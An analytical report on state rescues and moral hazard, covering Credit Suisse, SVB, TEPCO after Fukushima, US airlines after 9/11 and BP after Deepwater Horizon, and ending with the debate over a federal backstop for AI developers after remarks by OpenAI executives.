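Finance Minister Karin Keller-Sutter later said that she had little choice because of the possible economic damage. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) reports that she did not want Switzerland to be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank. Markets were already nervous about American banks, and nobody knew how investors would react to losing 57 billion francs over a weekend.

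The plan also fitted the problem badly, because it would have given a great deal of new capital to a bank that already met its capital requirements. Customers might have kept leaving anyway, whereas UBS offered a name they trusted. American investors held some of the bail-in bonds, too, and giving them shares at such short notice might have broken American securities law.

Resolution was still possible. FINMA had the documents ready, and the FSB later judged that resolution would have been a workable alternative. But the government took an easier option that weekend, as Chari and Kehoe's model of bailouts would predict.

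### Who lost at Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse's shareholders received less than half of what their shares had been worth on the Friday before the takeover. Holders of its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion francs, received nothing. Depositors lost nothing, and neither did holders of the bail-in bonds, which UBS took over.

Shareholders should normally lose everything before AT1 holders lose anything, as in the table above. FINMA instead wrote the bonds off while shareholders kept 3 billion francs, relying on a clause in the bond contracts, backed by an emergency decree. The next day, British and European Union authorities said publicly they would make shareholders bear losses first.

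The state took on a large risk to make the deal work. The central bank offered to lend up to 100 billion francs with a priority claim if Credit Suisse went bankrupt, and up to 100 billion more with a government guarantee. The government also agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on difficult assets, after UBS bore the first 5 billion. The two government guarantees totalled 109 billion francs, about a seventh of Switzerland's annual economic output.

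UBS gave up both guarantees in August 2023, after Credit Suisse had repaid the guaranteed loans. The federal government lost nothing and collected about 200 million francs in fees and interest. That sum is not a measure of what the support was worth, because a private insurer would have charged for the risk that the takeover went wrong, and none could have covered 109 billion francs over a weekend.

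The AT1 holders sued. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled in a partial decision that FINMA had acted unlawfully. The contracts allowed a write-off if the bank's capital fell too low or if it needed public support that would improve its capital. The judges found that Credit Suisse had enough capital and that the state's cash support did not meet the second condition. They also found that the decree lacked a sound constitutional basis. They cancelled FINMA's order but did not yet decide whether investors would get their bonds back. FINMA and UBS appealed to the Swiss Supreme Court.

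If the ruling stands, UBS or the state may have to compensate the one group of creditors who bore the losses. Lenders to other banks would also have reason to take the threat of an emergency write-off less seriously, since a court might reverse it years later.

### Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors

Silicon Valley Bank, or SVB, was the 16th-largest bank in the United States, with about $209 billion of assets. Its customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors, and its deposits roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the money into long-term government bonds and mortgage securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, losses that did not appear in its profits or capital came to more than $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity. The FDIC's $250,000 insurance limit left about 94 percent of SVB's deposits uninsured.

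On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Its customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

In 2018 Congress had raised the asset threshold for automatically applying the stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve then relaxed its own rules for banks like SVB. SVB did not have to issue bail-in debt, meet the standard requirement for easily sold assets or count unrealised losses on its bonds against its capital. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that tougher rules might not have saved SVB but would probably have made it stronger. It also blamed the bank's managers for neglecting an ordinary risk and supervisors for being slow to act.

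The FDIC must normally choose the resolution that costs its insurance fund least, even if uninsured depositors lose money. It first said that SVB's uninsured customers would get part of their money within a week and might get more as it sold the bank's assets. Two days later the government invoked a "systemic risk exception" and promised to repay them in full. Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management* explains that the exception lifts the usual limit on what the FDIC can spend. Invoking it requires two-thirds votes at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve and the approval of the Treasury secretary, who must consult the president.

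Officials feared that the run would spread. Signature Bank in New York had lost about a fifth of its deposits in a day, and the government closed it on 12 March under the same exception. Customers were also leaving First Republic, a larger bank in San Francisco. Start-ups with money stuck at SVB might have missed payroll. The belief that the state would save the giant banks also made it harder to let a smaller one fail, because many uninsured depositors elsewhere would probably have moved their money to the giants if they had seen SVB's customers lose theirs.

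The Federal Reserve announced a new lending programme the same evening. Banks could borrow for up to a year against government bonds at face value, even if the market price was lower. A bank could borrow $100 against a bond with a face value of $100 and a market price of $80, so it did not have to sell the bond at a loss. Dodd-Frank's limits had changed the form of the help but had not prevented it. The programme complied with the law because many banks could use it and the Treasury secretary had approved it.

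SVB's shareholders and unsecured bondholders got no protection, and its top managers lost their jobs. The FDIC initially estimated that the failure would cost its fund $20 billion. It charged other banks for the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature, which it then estimated at $16.3 billion. The charge was based on each bank's uninsured deposits, and the FDIC expected banks with more than $50 billion of assets to pay about 95 percent of it. This is similar to the second layer of the nuclear scheme, in which competitors pay after an accident. But SVB's depositors had paid nothing for insurance above $250,000, and the bank's ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion.

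### Partial success or failure?

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is an organisation owned by central banks. Its *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026) counts four banks that failed or needed rescuing that spring, with more than $1 trillion in total assets. The FDIC sold the fourth, First Republic, to JPMorgan Chase on 1 May.

The reforms arguably succeeded in part. Depositors kept their money, no wider financial crisis followed, and neither country's taxpayers ended up with a direct loss. Shareholders did badly at all four banks. The FSB (2023) reviewed the failures and upheld the international framework, arguing that countries needed to put it into practice better. The framework's supporters can also cite Credit Suisse's extra capital, which helped to reassure creditors and the buyer, and the plan FINMA had prepared, which gave the government a fallback if UBS refused.

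Critics reply that regulators had spent more than a decade preparing to resolve a bank like Credit Suisse and then did not use the procedure. Switzerland instead relied on emergency law, public guarantees and a merger that left it with one giant bank. The United States fully protected uninsured depositors at a bank that regulators had not thought dangerous enough for the strictest rules. Like Switzerland, it also helped large banks become larger.

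The critics have the stronger argument on moral hazard. A rescue that costs taxpayers nothing can still lead creditors to expect another. The reforms depended on bail-in bondholders fearing losses, and at Credit Suisse those bondholders lost nothing. Lenders to a large Swiss bank and large depositors at medium-sized American banks had reason to raise their estimate of *p*, the chance of a rescue in the IMF's formula for credit spreads.

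Shareholders, however, lost heavily in Switzerland and almost everything in the United States, so anyone who bought bank shares expecting a rescue like those of 2008 was disappointed. The AT1 holders also lost more than most had thought possible. And if a bail-in of Credit Suisse had set off a wider crisis, the same critics might now cite it as proof that bail-ins don't work. Two cases from a single month are too little evidence to establish how governments will behave next time.

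Switzerland cannot repeat the Credit Suisse sale if UBS fails, because no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy it. A workable resolution plan is therefore more important, but also more frightening to use, since UBS's assets are about twice Swiss GDP.

The FSB asked whether more banks should have to plan for resolution and issue bail-in debt, since SVB had turned out to be systemic without being on the global list. In August 2023, American regulators proposed requiring banks with more than $100 billion of assets to issue such debt, but they did not adopt the rule in the following two years. In its 2023 resolution report, the FSB also promised to examine whether governments could provide enough emergency funding to a bank in resolution. Relying on government funding is awkward for a framework meant to end bailouts, although lending to a bank whose owners and bondholders have already taken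 the losses is very different from rescuing them.

### Switzerland raises its requirements

The main Swiss reform concerns UBS's foreign subsidiaries. A parent bank counts its stake in a subsidiary as an asset, but if it bought the stake partly with borrowed money, a fall in the subsidiary's value can quickly use up the parent's capital. This happened at Credit Suisse, and the bank then found it harder to sell foreign businesses because selling at a low price would have exposed the loss.

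According to Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026), UBS must currently fund about 45 percent of the value of these subsidiaries with its highest-quality capital and may use AT1 bonds for another 17 percent. For a subsidiary worth $50 billion, the parent would need $22.5 billion of that capital. If the subsidiary lost $30 billion, the parent would have to cover the remaining $7.5 billion with AT1 bonds or with capital it needs for the rest of its business. If the requirement were 90 percent, the parent would have $45 billion, enough to absorb the loss.

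The government proposed 100 percent. On 23 September 2026 the Council of States, the upper house of parliament, chose 90 percent by 29 votes to 16, as trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026) reports. A committee of the lower house, the National Council, backed the same figure on 24 November by 13 votes to 12; most of the minority wanted 80 percent. The full National Council was due to take up the bill in December. If it changes the figure, the two houses will probably have to agree on one in spring 2027, and opponents could still force a referendum.

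UBS estimates that the 90 percent rule would add about $16 billion to its capital requirement, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries*. The Swiss Bankers Association attacked the committee's decision within hours, warning of consequences far beyond UBS and the financial centre, according to finews' *Swiss Bankers Association makes urgent appeal to National Council* (2026). More equity may well make some loans more expensive, but part of what UBS would lose is a benefit it gets because the Swiss public bears some of its risk.

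### The United States lowers some of its own

American regulators have moved the other way. In 2023 they proposed raising capital requirements for large banks by about 16 percent, and a year later they reduced the proposed increase to 9 percent for the largest (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*), but they adopted neither plan.

In late 2025 regulators finished loosening the leverage rule, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures regardless of risk. The largest banks' parent companies used to need 5 percent and now need 3 percent plus half their Basel surcharge, so a bank with a 2 percent surcharge needs 4 percent. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, says in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (2026) that this restores the rule to its role as a backstop to risk-based requirements. A bank constrained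 mainly by the leverage rule has a reason to swap safe assets for riskier ones, because both require the same capital. But risk weights can also be wrong, and SVB got into trouble with bonds that the rules treated as among the safest assets a bank could own.

Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework Part I* (2026) describes three further proposals that regulators published on 19 March 2026. One of them, issued by the Federal Reserve alone, would lower the surcharges. Orrick (2026), a law firm, explains that it would divide the coefficients in the American score by 1.2 and then index them to economic growth. If the whole score fell in proportion, a bank that now scores 600 would score 500, and its surcharge would fall from 3 to about 2.5 percent. The proposal would also reduce the weight of short-term funding from roughly 30 percent of the score to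 20 percent. The surcharge would move in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, and banks would report averages for some measures, so they would gain less by shrinking briefly at the end of the year.

Bowman argues that the coefficients have stayed fixed since 2015, so surcharges have risen even though the largest banks have grown roughly in line with the economy. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, was the only dissenter in the 6 to 1 vote. He said in his dissent (Federal Reserve, 2026) that the surcharge change would cut the largest banks' core capital requirements by 3.8 percent, or $33 billion, and that he saw no justification for it. He also rejected the argument that American surcharges should follow Basel's, because the two methods were designed to measure different things.

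The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, argues in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that the cut is too small. It points out that the economy has grown by 91 percent in cash terms since the Federal Reserve set the coefficients. Dividing them by 1.91 would lower the same bank's score from 600 to about 314 and its surcharge to 1.5 percent.

Bowman has a reasonable case for indexing, because a bank that grows with the economy does not obviously become more dangerous to it. The case for cutting requirements now is weaker. It depends on the 2015 surcharges having been high enough, and the events of 2023 give no particular reason to think they were.

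Other parts of the package would raise requirements, but according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, a Federal Reserve official put the total reduction across all banks at $20 billion to $21 billion, before changes to stress tests and the leverage rule. One part, a direct response to SVB, would require banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion of assets to count unrealised losses on bonds they class as available for sale against their capital, after a five-year transition. But most of SVB's unrealised losses were on bonds it said it would keep until they matured, which this rule would not cover.

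Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported on 2 December that the gap between American and Basel surcharges is now the widest on record, with six banks facing a higher surcharge under the American rules. Bowman testified the day before that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the new rules shortly, but gave no date.

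## TEPCO after Fukushima: a rescue where the law set no cap

Rescued banks had mostly lost their own money and their lenders', whereas a company that causes a disaster owes money to strangers it harmed, and the public may despise it by the time it needs help. An AI developer would probably be in that position after a catastrophe, so industrial disasters are in some ways a closer parallel than bank failures.

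Japan rescued Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which supplied the Tokyo region with electricity and ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the plant's cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and tens of thousands of people had to leave their homes.

### Unlimited liability, little insurance

American law caps what the nuclear industry owes after an accident, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) describes Japan as one of the few countries to have chosen unlimited liability. Under the *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961), as it stood in 2011, an operator had to pay for all nuclear damage even if it had done nothing wrong. Victims could not sue anyone else, such as the reactor's maker.

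But an operator needed only 120 billion yen of cover for each site, about $1.5 billion at the time. It bought insurance for ordinary accidents and paid the state a fee to cover what insurers excluded, including earthquakes and tsunamis. TEPCO's shares were worth about 3.4 trillion yen just before the accident. Although the law set no cap on the company's liability, in practice its shareholders could lose no more than that, however large the damage.

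The 1961 Act also required the government to give an operator whatever aid it needed to pay claims larger than the required cover. This applied only if parliament approved the money and the government thought the aid necessary for the Act's purposes, which were to protect victims and to help the nuclear industry develop soundly. TEPCO's lenders before 2011 therefore had something between a written guarantee and an implicit one, because the statute made a rescue likely but did not promise an amount.

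TEPCO could have avoided paying only if the damage had been legally attributed to a "grave natural disaster of an exceptional character." The earthquake was the strongest ever recorded in Japan. If the exception had applied, TEPCO would have owed nothing and the government would have had to help the victims itself. The government's spokesman, Yukio Edano, told a parliamentary committee that the exception should not apply, because a disaster of that size had happened before and the risk was known (Insurance Journal, 2011).

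The courts would have made the final decision on the exception only if TEPCO had invoked it against claimants, which it did not do. By May 2011 it was asking for state aid, and the government required, among other conditions, that TEPCO not set a ceiling on compensation in advance. The government thus held the company fully liable while giving it the money to pay.

### How the money reaches the victims

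In August 2011 parliament passed the *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011), which set up a public body to act as an intermediary between TEPCO and the treasury. The corporation could give a nuclear operator grants, lend it money, guarantee its debts, or buy its bonds and shares. The law explicitly covered accidents that had already happened. It based the state's role on the "social responsibility" the state bore for having promoted nuclear power.

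When TEPCO expects to pay out more than it has received so far, it applies to the corporation for a grant. The corporation holds special government bonds, which pay no interest and which it cannot sell. It cashes in as many as it needs and passes the money to TEPCO, which pays the victims. Every Japanese nuclear operator pays the corporation an annual contribution, and TEPCO pays an extra one. The corporation hands its surplus to the treasury until the government has recovered the face value of the bonds.

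TEPCO receives this money as a grant, which it can record as income with no fixed debt to set against it. News reports often call it an interest-free loan, as VOA's *Japan Says Repayment of TEPCO Fukushima Cleanup Delayed* does, but an ordinary loan would have left TEPCO owing far more than it owned. The corporation decides each year how much extra TEPCO must contribute, and the 2011 Act requires it to set the amount as high as possible without endangering the electricity supply. TEPCO therefore pays less when it earns less, which no commercial lender would have agreed to for sums this large.

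The grants paid for compensation, but TEPCO also had to make the wrecked plant safe and buy fuel to replace its nuclear power. Its losses were using up its capital. In July 2012 the corporation bought 1 trillion yen of new shares, which gave it just over half of the votes and an option to raise its stake above two-thirds.

The government has repeatedly underestimated the bill. The economy ministry's *東京電力の賠償費用等の見通しと交付国債の発行限度額の見直しについて* (2024) shows that the limit on the special bonds rose from 5 trillion yen in 2011 to 9 trillion in 2013, 13.5 trillion in 2016 and 15.4 trillion in 2024. It puts the total cost of the accident at 23.4 trillion yen, divided as follows.

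| Cost | Trillion yen | Who is meant to pay in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 9.2 | Nuclear operators, with an extra contribution from TEPCO; electricity customers |
| Decontamination | 4.0 | The corporation, from its profit on TEPCO shares |
| Storage of contaminated soil | 2.2 | The state's energy budget |
| Decommissioning the plant | 8.0 | TEPCO |

The special bonds finance everything except decommissioning. By 23 July 2026 TEPCO had received about 11.55 trillion yen in grants, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). That was about 60 times the 188.9 billion yen supplied by the state indemnity contract TEPCO had paid for before the accident. TEPCO's July application was its 171st. A list of announcements by TEPCO (2026) shows that the assistance was continuing in late November.

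### A premium collected afterwards

TEPCO's competitors help repay the state, much as American reactor operators would have to contribute after an accident that exceeded the private insurance. For most of the 2010s, Japan's nuclear operators paid about 163 billion yen a year in ordinary contributions, of which TEPCO owed roughly a third. But Japan's utilities learned of their scheme five months after the meltdowns, whereas American operators agreed to theirs before it was needed for any accident.

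About 2.4 trillion yen comes from electricity customers nationwide, including those of suppliers that own no reactors. METI reasons that the industry should have been saving for a large accident long before 2011. It estimates the shortfall by applying today's contribution per kilowatt to the reactors operators had in earlier decades, then subtracting what they had paid or expected to pay by March 2020. Customers cover the shortfall through grid charges of about 60 billion yen a year for some 40 years from 2020.

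Japan collects a premium for this rescue, unlike the disaster relief that economists describe as "insurance without a premium." But it collects the premium after the disaster, and largely from people who neither owned TEPCO nor had any say in how it ran its reactors, so the charge cannot have made TEPCO more careful before 2011.

To cover the cost of decontamination, the corporation needs a profit of 4 trillion yen on shares it bought for 1 trillion, so it would have to sell them for about five times what it paid. The government therefore has a strong financial interest in TEPCO's success, and TEPCO's private shareholders benefit from whatever the government does to raise the share price. If the sale brings in too little, the government plans to work out with TEPCO and others how to repay the rest.

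According to VOA, the Board of Audit, which checks the Japanese government's accounts, reported in 2022 that TEPCO's required payments had dropped from 70 billion yen a year to 40 billion, and that full repayment could take 42 years in the worst case. At 40 billion a year, TEPCO's extra contribution alone would take 230 years to cover the 9.2 trillion yen of compensation, so most of the money has to come from the ordinary contributions.

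The taxpayer also bears the interest. The Board of Audit put this at 218 billion yen when the bond limit was 13.5 trillion, according to *Study: Interest on TEPCO loans to cost taxpayers 218 billion yen*, an Asahi newspaper report. The estimate is low because the Japanese government could then borrow at close to zero. If the state pays out 100 billion yen today and gets it back in 40 equal annual instalments, those instalments are worth only 68 billion today at an interest rate of 2 percent, so 32 billion is a gift even if every instalment arrives on time. A private lender would have valued the gift more highly, because it would have had to consider the chance that TEPCO never paid.

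### Victims and lenders

The victims received far more than a bankrupt TEPCO could have paid. TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) shows total payments of 11.55 trillion yen by April 2025. About 4 trillion yen went to individuals, including 447 billion to people who had left areas outside the official evacuation zones. Most of the rest falls under TEPCO's category for businesses and the self-employed, which includes decontamination.

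Victims still had to claim from the company that had harmed them, and many had to sue to get more. After TEPCO's losses in seven group lawsuits became final in 2022, an official panel revised the compensation guidelines, and METI expected about 1.48 million people to receive more. People from the evacuation zones would get an extra 500,000 to 2.8 million yen, but most of the others would get only 80,000 yen more.

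In June 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled in four of the group lawsuits that the government was not liable to the victims, according to a bulletin from the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which campaigns against nuclear power.

TEPCO's lenders did best. The company repaid its roughly 5 trillion yen of outstanding bonds in full and on time. Banks lent it nearly 2 trillion yen within weeks of the accident. In May 2011 Edano suggested that they forgive some of what TEPCO owed them, but they refused, and later lent it more. Lenders to Continental Illinois and its parent also lost nothing in that bank's rescue.

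The government had a legal reason to protect TEPCO's bondholders. Under Japanese law, a power company's bondholders ranked ahead of compensation claimants, so in an ordinary bankruptcy they might have taken most of what TEPCO had. Many investors also owned its bonds, and the government feared for the rest of the bond market. But the government could have let TEPCO go bankrupt and paid the victims directly. Japan Airlines had gone through a court-supervised restructuring the year before. Its shareholders lost everything and its lenders forgave a large part of its debt, while its planes kept flying with state support. TEPCO would have been harder to restructure, since nobody knew how much it owed and its staff were still trying to control three melted reactors. Those were good reasons for delay in 2011, but they weakened as the emergency passed.

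### Shareholders and managers

TEPCO's shares fell from about 2,100 yen on the day of the earthquake to below 200 within three months. TEPCO has not paid a dividend since, and the corporation's purchase of new shares in 2012 halved the old shareholders' voting power. But they kept their shares, which still trade in the main section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The 2011 Act only required TEPCO to ask its shareholders and other interested parties for "necessary cooperation".

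For someone deciding in 2010 how much to spend on a seawall, losing more than 90 percent would have been nearly as frightening as losing everything. The rescue saved the shareholders something, mainly the chance of a recovery, but it probably weakened their incentives much less than the lenders'.

TEPCO's president at the time of the accident resigned within months, and the chairman left in 2012. Shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to TEPCO. The shareholders argued that managers had ignored estimates, based on a 2002 government earthquake assessment, that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the plant. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the former executives to pay 13.3 trillion yen, about $92 billion. Taipei Times (2025) reports that this was thought to be the largest award in a Japanese civil suit.

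The executives argued in their defence that the government was funding most of the compensation, decontamination and storage, which limited TEPCO's own share of those costs to about 510 billion yen by March 2021, according to The Japan Times' *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima* (2022). TEPCO took their side and made the same argument. In effect, the company told the court that the rescue had given it a de facto cap, at least up to then. The accident was still expensive for TEPCO, which had also spent about 1.56 trillion yen on decommissioning.

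The district court awarded the full amount anyway, but the Tokyo High Court overturned the verdict in June 2025. It held that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court, which had already cleared two of the executives of criminal liability, as the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* explains.

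The High Court's decision can be reconciled with Edano's statement in 2011 that the risk was known, because they answer different legal questions. A nuclear operator is liable even without fault, while an executive is liable only if at fault. If the decision stands, the executives will owe nothing, although the company was liable for all of the damage. An award of 13.3 trillion yen against four individuals would have been mostly symbolic, since they could have paid only a tiny part of it.

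It is hard to tell whether the prospect of state aid made TEPCO careless before 2011. Its executives maintained that they had not thought such a large tsunami likely. Someone who believes a disaster will not happen has little reason to think about who would pay for it, so overconfidence could explain the missing precautions without moral hazard. Unlimited liability should have encouraged caution, but it was evidently not enough to prevent the accident.

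### Fifteen years later

Japan's power companies asked for a liability cap after Fukushima, with the state paying anything above it. The government refused because, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), it thought neither local residents nor the wider public would accept a system in which the company responsible for an accident did not remain fully responsible to the end. The law therefore still makes operators liable without limit, even though the state rescued TEPCO in the law's one large test.

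TEPCO remains under state control and short of money. In January 2026 the government approved a new business plan, TEPCO's *Application for the Amendment of the Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026). The plan includes 3.1 trillion yen of savings over ten years and the sale of about 200 billion yen of assets within three (Jiji Press, *TEPCO to Cut 3.1-T.-Yen Costs over 10 Yrs under New Biz Plan*).

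On 4 December Jiji reported in *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026) that TEPCO might put its nonnuclear businesses into a separate holding company and sell more than half of it. TEPCO is talking to five possible partners about a plan to invest around 10 trillion yen by fiscal 2035, partly to attract data centres. The government might receive a "golden share" that would let it veto decisions such as asset sales. TEPCO still needs about 500 billion yen a year for compensation and decommissioning.

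### American airlines after 11 September 2001

Congress rescued US airlines much faster. On 11 September 2001, hijackers crashed four American Airlines and United Airlines planes, killing nearly 3,000 people. The government closed US airspace for two days, and passengers stayed away for months. Insurers gave notice that within a week they would cut the airlines' cover for damage on the ground from war and terrorism to $50 million. Many airlines could not fly without more cover than that.

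President Bush signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act on 22 September, 11 days after the attacks. It offered airlines $5 billion in grants for their losses and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. In the same act, Congress retroactively capped the airlines' liability for the attacks at their existing insurance, about $1.5 billion for each plane.

The cap protected the airlines from claims that could easily have destroyed them. The parent companies of American and United had a combined market value of well under $10 billion the day before the attacks, and they could have faced claims for thousands of deaths and the destruction of the World Trade Center. Families argued that airlines had screened passengers carelessly, and in 2003 a federal judge allowed such claims to go ahead.

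Congress created a compensation fund with no fixed budget for victims of the 9/11 attacks. People who accepted its money gave up the right to sue the airlines. About 97 percent of the families of those killed took part, and the fund paid them and the injured about $7 billion. Unlike TEPCO's victims, these claimants did not have to seek compensation from the company, and taxpayers did not expect the industry to repay the money. *Catastrophe, Compensation, and Justice* (Feldman, 2013) suggests that Fukushima could have been the Japanese government's "9/11 moment", but Japan kept TEPCO as the intermediary between the government and the victims.

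The rest of the airline package was less generous than it looked. More than 400 carriers received grants, but the loan guarantee board approved only a handful of guarantees, worth about $1.6 billion. It charged fees and took options on some of the airlines' shares. In 2002 it turned down United, which filed for bankruptcy that December but kept flying. When United left bankruptcy in 2006, its old shares were worthless. Congress had protected the airlines from liability for the attacks but left their shareholders to bear the decade's other losses.

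### BP after Deepwater Horizon

BP paid for its own disaster, the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill. In April 2010 the drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and oil poured from BP's well for 87 days. American law required BP to pay the full cleanup cost but capped its liability for other damage, such as lost income from fishing and tourism, at $75 million.

The cap did not apply if BP had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules, so a court might have ruled that it didn't protect BP. BP promised to pay all legitimate claims and later formally waived the cap. In June, after a meeting with President Obama, it agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. It also stopped its dividend for the rest of the year and sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of oilfields and other assets. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent. A year later BP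 agreed to pay $20.8 billion to settle claims by the federal government and the Gulf states.

The law capped BP's liability for damages at $75 million, but BP paid its victims with its own money. It estimates that the spill has cost it more than $65 billion, including the clean-up and penalties that the cap never covered. TEPCO had no cap, yet most of the money it paid to victims came from others.

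BP's shares lost more than half their value in about two months, and the price of insuring its debt against default rose more than tenfold, so lenders did not count on a rescue. The chief executive left that autumn. Shareholders kept a profitable company, which gave BP a good reason to cooperate. BP earned much of its money in the United States and needed the government's permission to keep drilling there.

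BP did use public help. The Coast Guard directed the response, with thousands of government staff, but the government billed BP, which reimbursed much or all of the cost. BP benefited more from tax deductions. In mid-2010 it set aside about $32 billion for the spill and expected the charge to reduce its taxes by about $10 billion. A tax deduction slightly weakens the incentive to be careful, but it does not cap the loss, because BP still bore roughly two-thirds of every extra dollar. TEPCO and the other Japanese operators can also deduct their contributions from taxable income.

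### What separates rescue from refusal

The clearest difference between TEPCO and BP is their ability to pay. The Fukushima accident will cost about seven times TEPCO's prior market value, while the oil spill cost BP about a third of its own. BP could sell assets and spread its payments over many years. If its bill had been $500 billion, the American and British governments would have faced a much harder decision, so their treatment of BP is weak evidence that they would always refuse to help an oil company.

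A company that can't pay for the damage it causes won't necessarily be rescued. In 2013 a runaway oil train destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and killed 47 people. The railway had only 25 million Canadian dollars of insurance and went bankrupt within weeks. Governments paid for much of the clean-up, but they didn't rescue the railway because nobody needed that particular company enough.

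TEPCO and the airlines provided services that their customers could not quickly replace. Tokyo had no second electricity grid, and the surviving American airlines could not have absorbed all of American's and United's passengers at once. Oil buyers could turn to BP's competitors, and another company could have bought BP's wells. But even an essential service can continue under new owners, as happened in the bankruptcies of Japan Airlines and United. The need for electricity therefore explains why the Japanese government had to keep the power stations running, but it does not by itself explain why TEPCO's shareholders kept their shares and its lenders were repaid in full.

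Blame seems to affect the terms of a rescue more than whether it happens. Most Americans blamed the hijackers for the September 11 attacks, and Congress could present the airlines as fellow victims. It gave them money and a liability cap without taking control. The Japanese public was furious with TEPCO. The government still rescued the company, but demanded unlimited compensation, new managers and a majority stake. The government had promoted nuclear power for decades and its own regulators had approved the plant, so it could not easily treat the accident as a private matter. BP could not be presented as a victim and had no comparable government partner, so a politician who proposed spending public money on it in the summer of 2010 would have found few allies.

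How quickly governments had to act also varied, and depended less on the victims than on insurers and lenders. Courts can take years to decide how much a company owes, which gives a government time to design a rescue that protects fewer people from losses. The airlines had only days because they were losing both insurance and passengers. TEPCO's banks supplied enough cash for parliament to spend five months on a law, and the state did not take its stake until 16 months after the accident. Yet the lenders still avoided losses, so extra time does not guarantee a stricter rescue.

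These three cases cannot show which condition matters most, because BP differed from the other two on nearly all of them. It was solvent, easier to replace, widely blamed and in no immediate need of cash. A study of many disasters might separate the effects of these conditions.

The two rescues among these three cases also can't be used to estimate the probability of rescue, since the cases are famous partly because so much money was at stake. Including Lac-Mégantic would change the proportion, and many smaller companies have gone bankrupt after harming people, with little attention outside their region. The count also depends on what qualifies as a rescue. Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian power company, went bankrupt in 2019 with about $30 billion of expected wildfire claims. It kept supplying electricity, paid many of the victims partly in its own shares, and left its old shareholders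 with a smaller stake. California did not pay those claims, but it set up a fund of about $21 billion, financed by power companies and their customers, to help pay for future fires.

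## OpenAI's "backstop" remark and the American debate over AI bailouts

The US government has not yet had to choose between saving a frontier AI developer and letting it fail. Since November 2025, when remarks by two OpenAI executives came out on the same day, Americans have been arguing about what the government would do. One executive was talking about disasters and the other about loans, but many people took their remarks together as a request for a bailout.

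### The insurer of last resort and the "backstop"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, addressed the subject first, in an on-stage podcast interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on 17 October 2025 (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). Cowen said that the government insured nuclear power plants and asked whether AI companies were heading the same way. (This was a loose description, since private insurers and reactor operators now pay first.) Altman answered that once something is big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", whether or not this is written down. He thought the government would end up in that role for AI too, given the economic impact he expected. But he did not expect it to issue the insurance policies, and later said he did not want it to.

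Altman's remark is close to a definition of an implicit guarantee, and the company he heads might benefit from one. But he didn't say whom the government would protect. An insurer of last resort might pay the victims of an accident, keep the company alive, or both.

Conversations with Tyler (2025) released the recording on 5 November, the same day that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* event how the industry might pay for its data-centre chips. Friar suggested that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow the financing to happen. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly," and added that a guarantee would make borrowing cheaper and let builders borrow a larger share of the cost. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, quoted the exchange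 in a letter to Altman the following January.

If a federal guarantee let AI companies borrow a larger share of the price of their chips, taxpayers could bear much of the loss in a crash. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips with $4 billion of its own money and a $6 billion loan. If the chips lose half their value and the company fails, its owners lose $4 billion and the lender loses $1 billion. With a federal guarantee, a lender might lend $9 billion against the same chips. In the same crash, the owners would lose $1 billion, the lender nothing, and taxpayers $4 billion.

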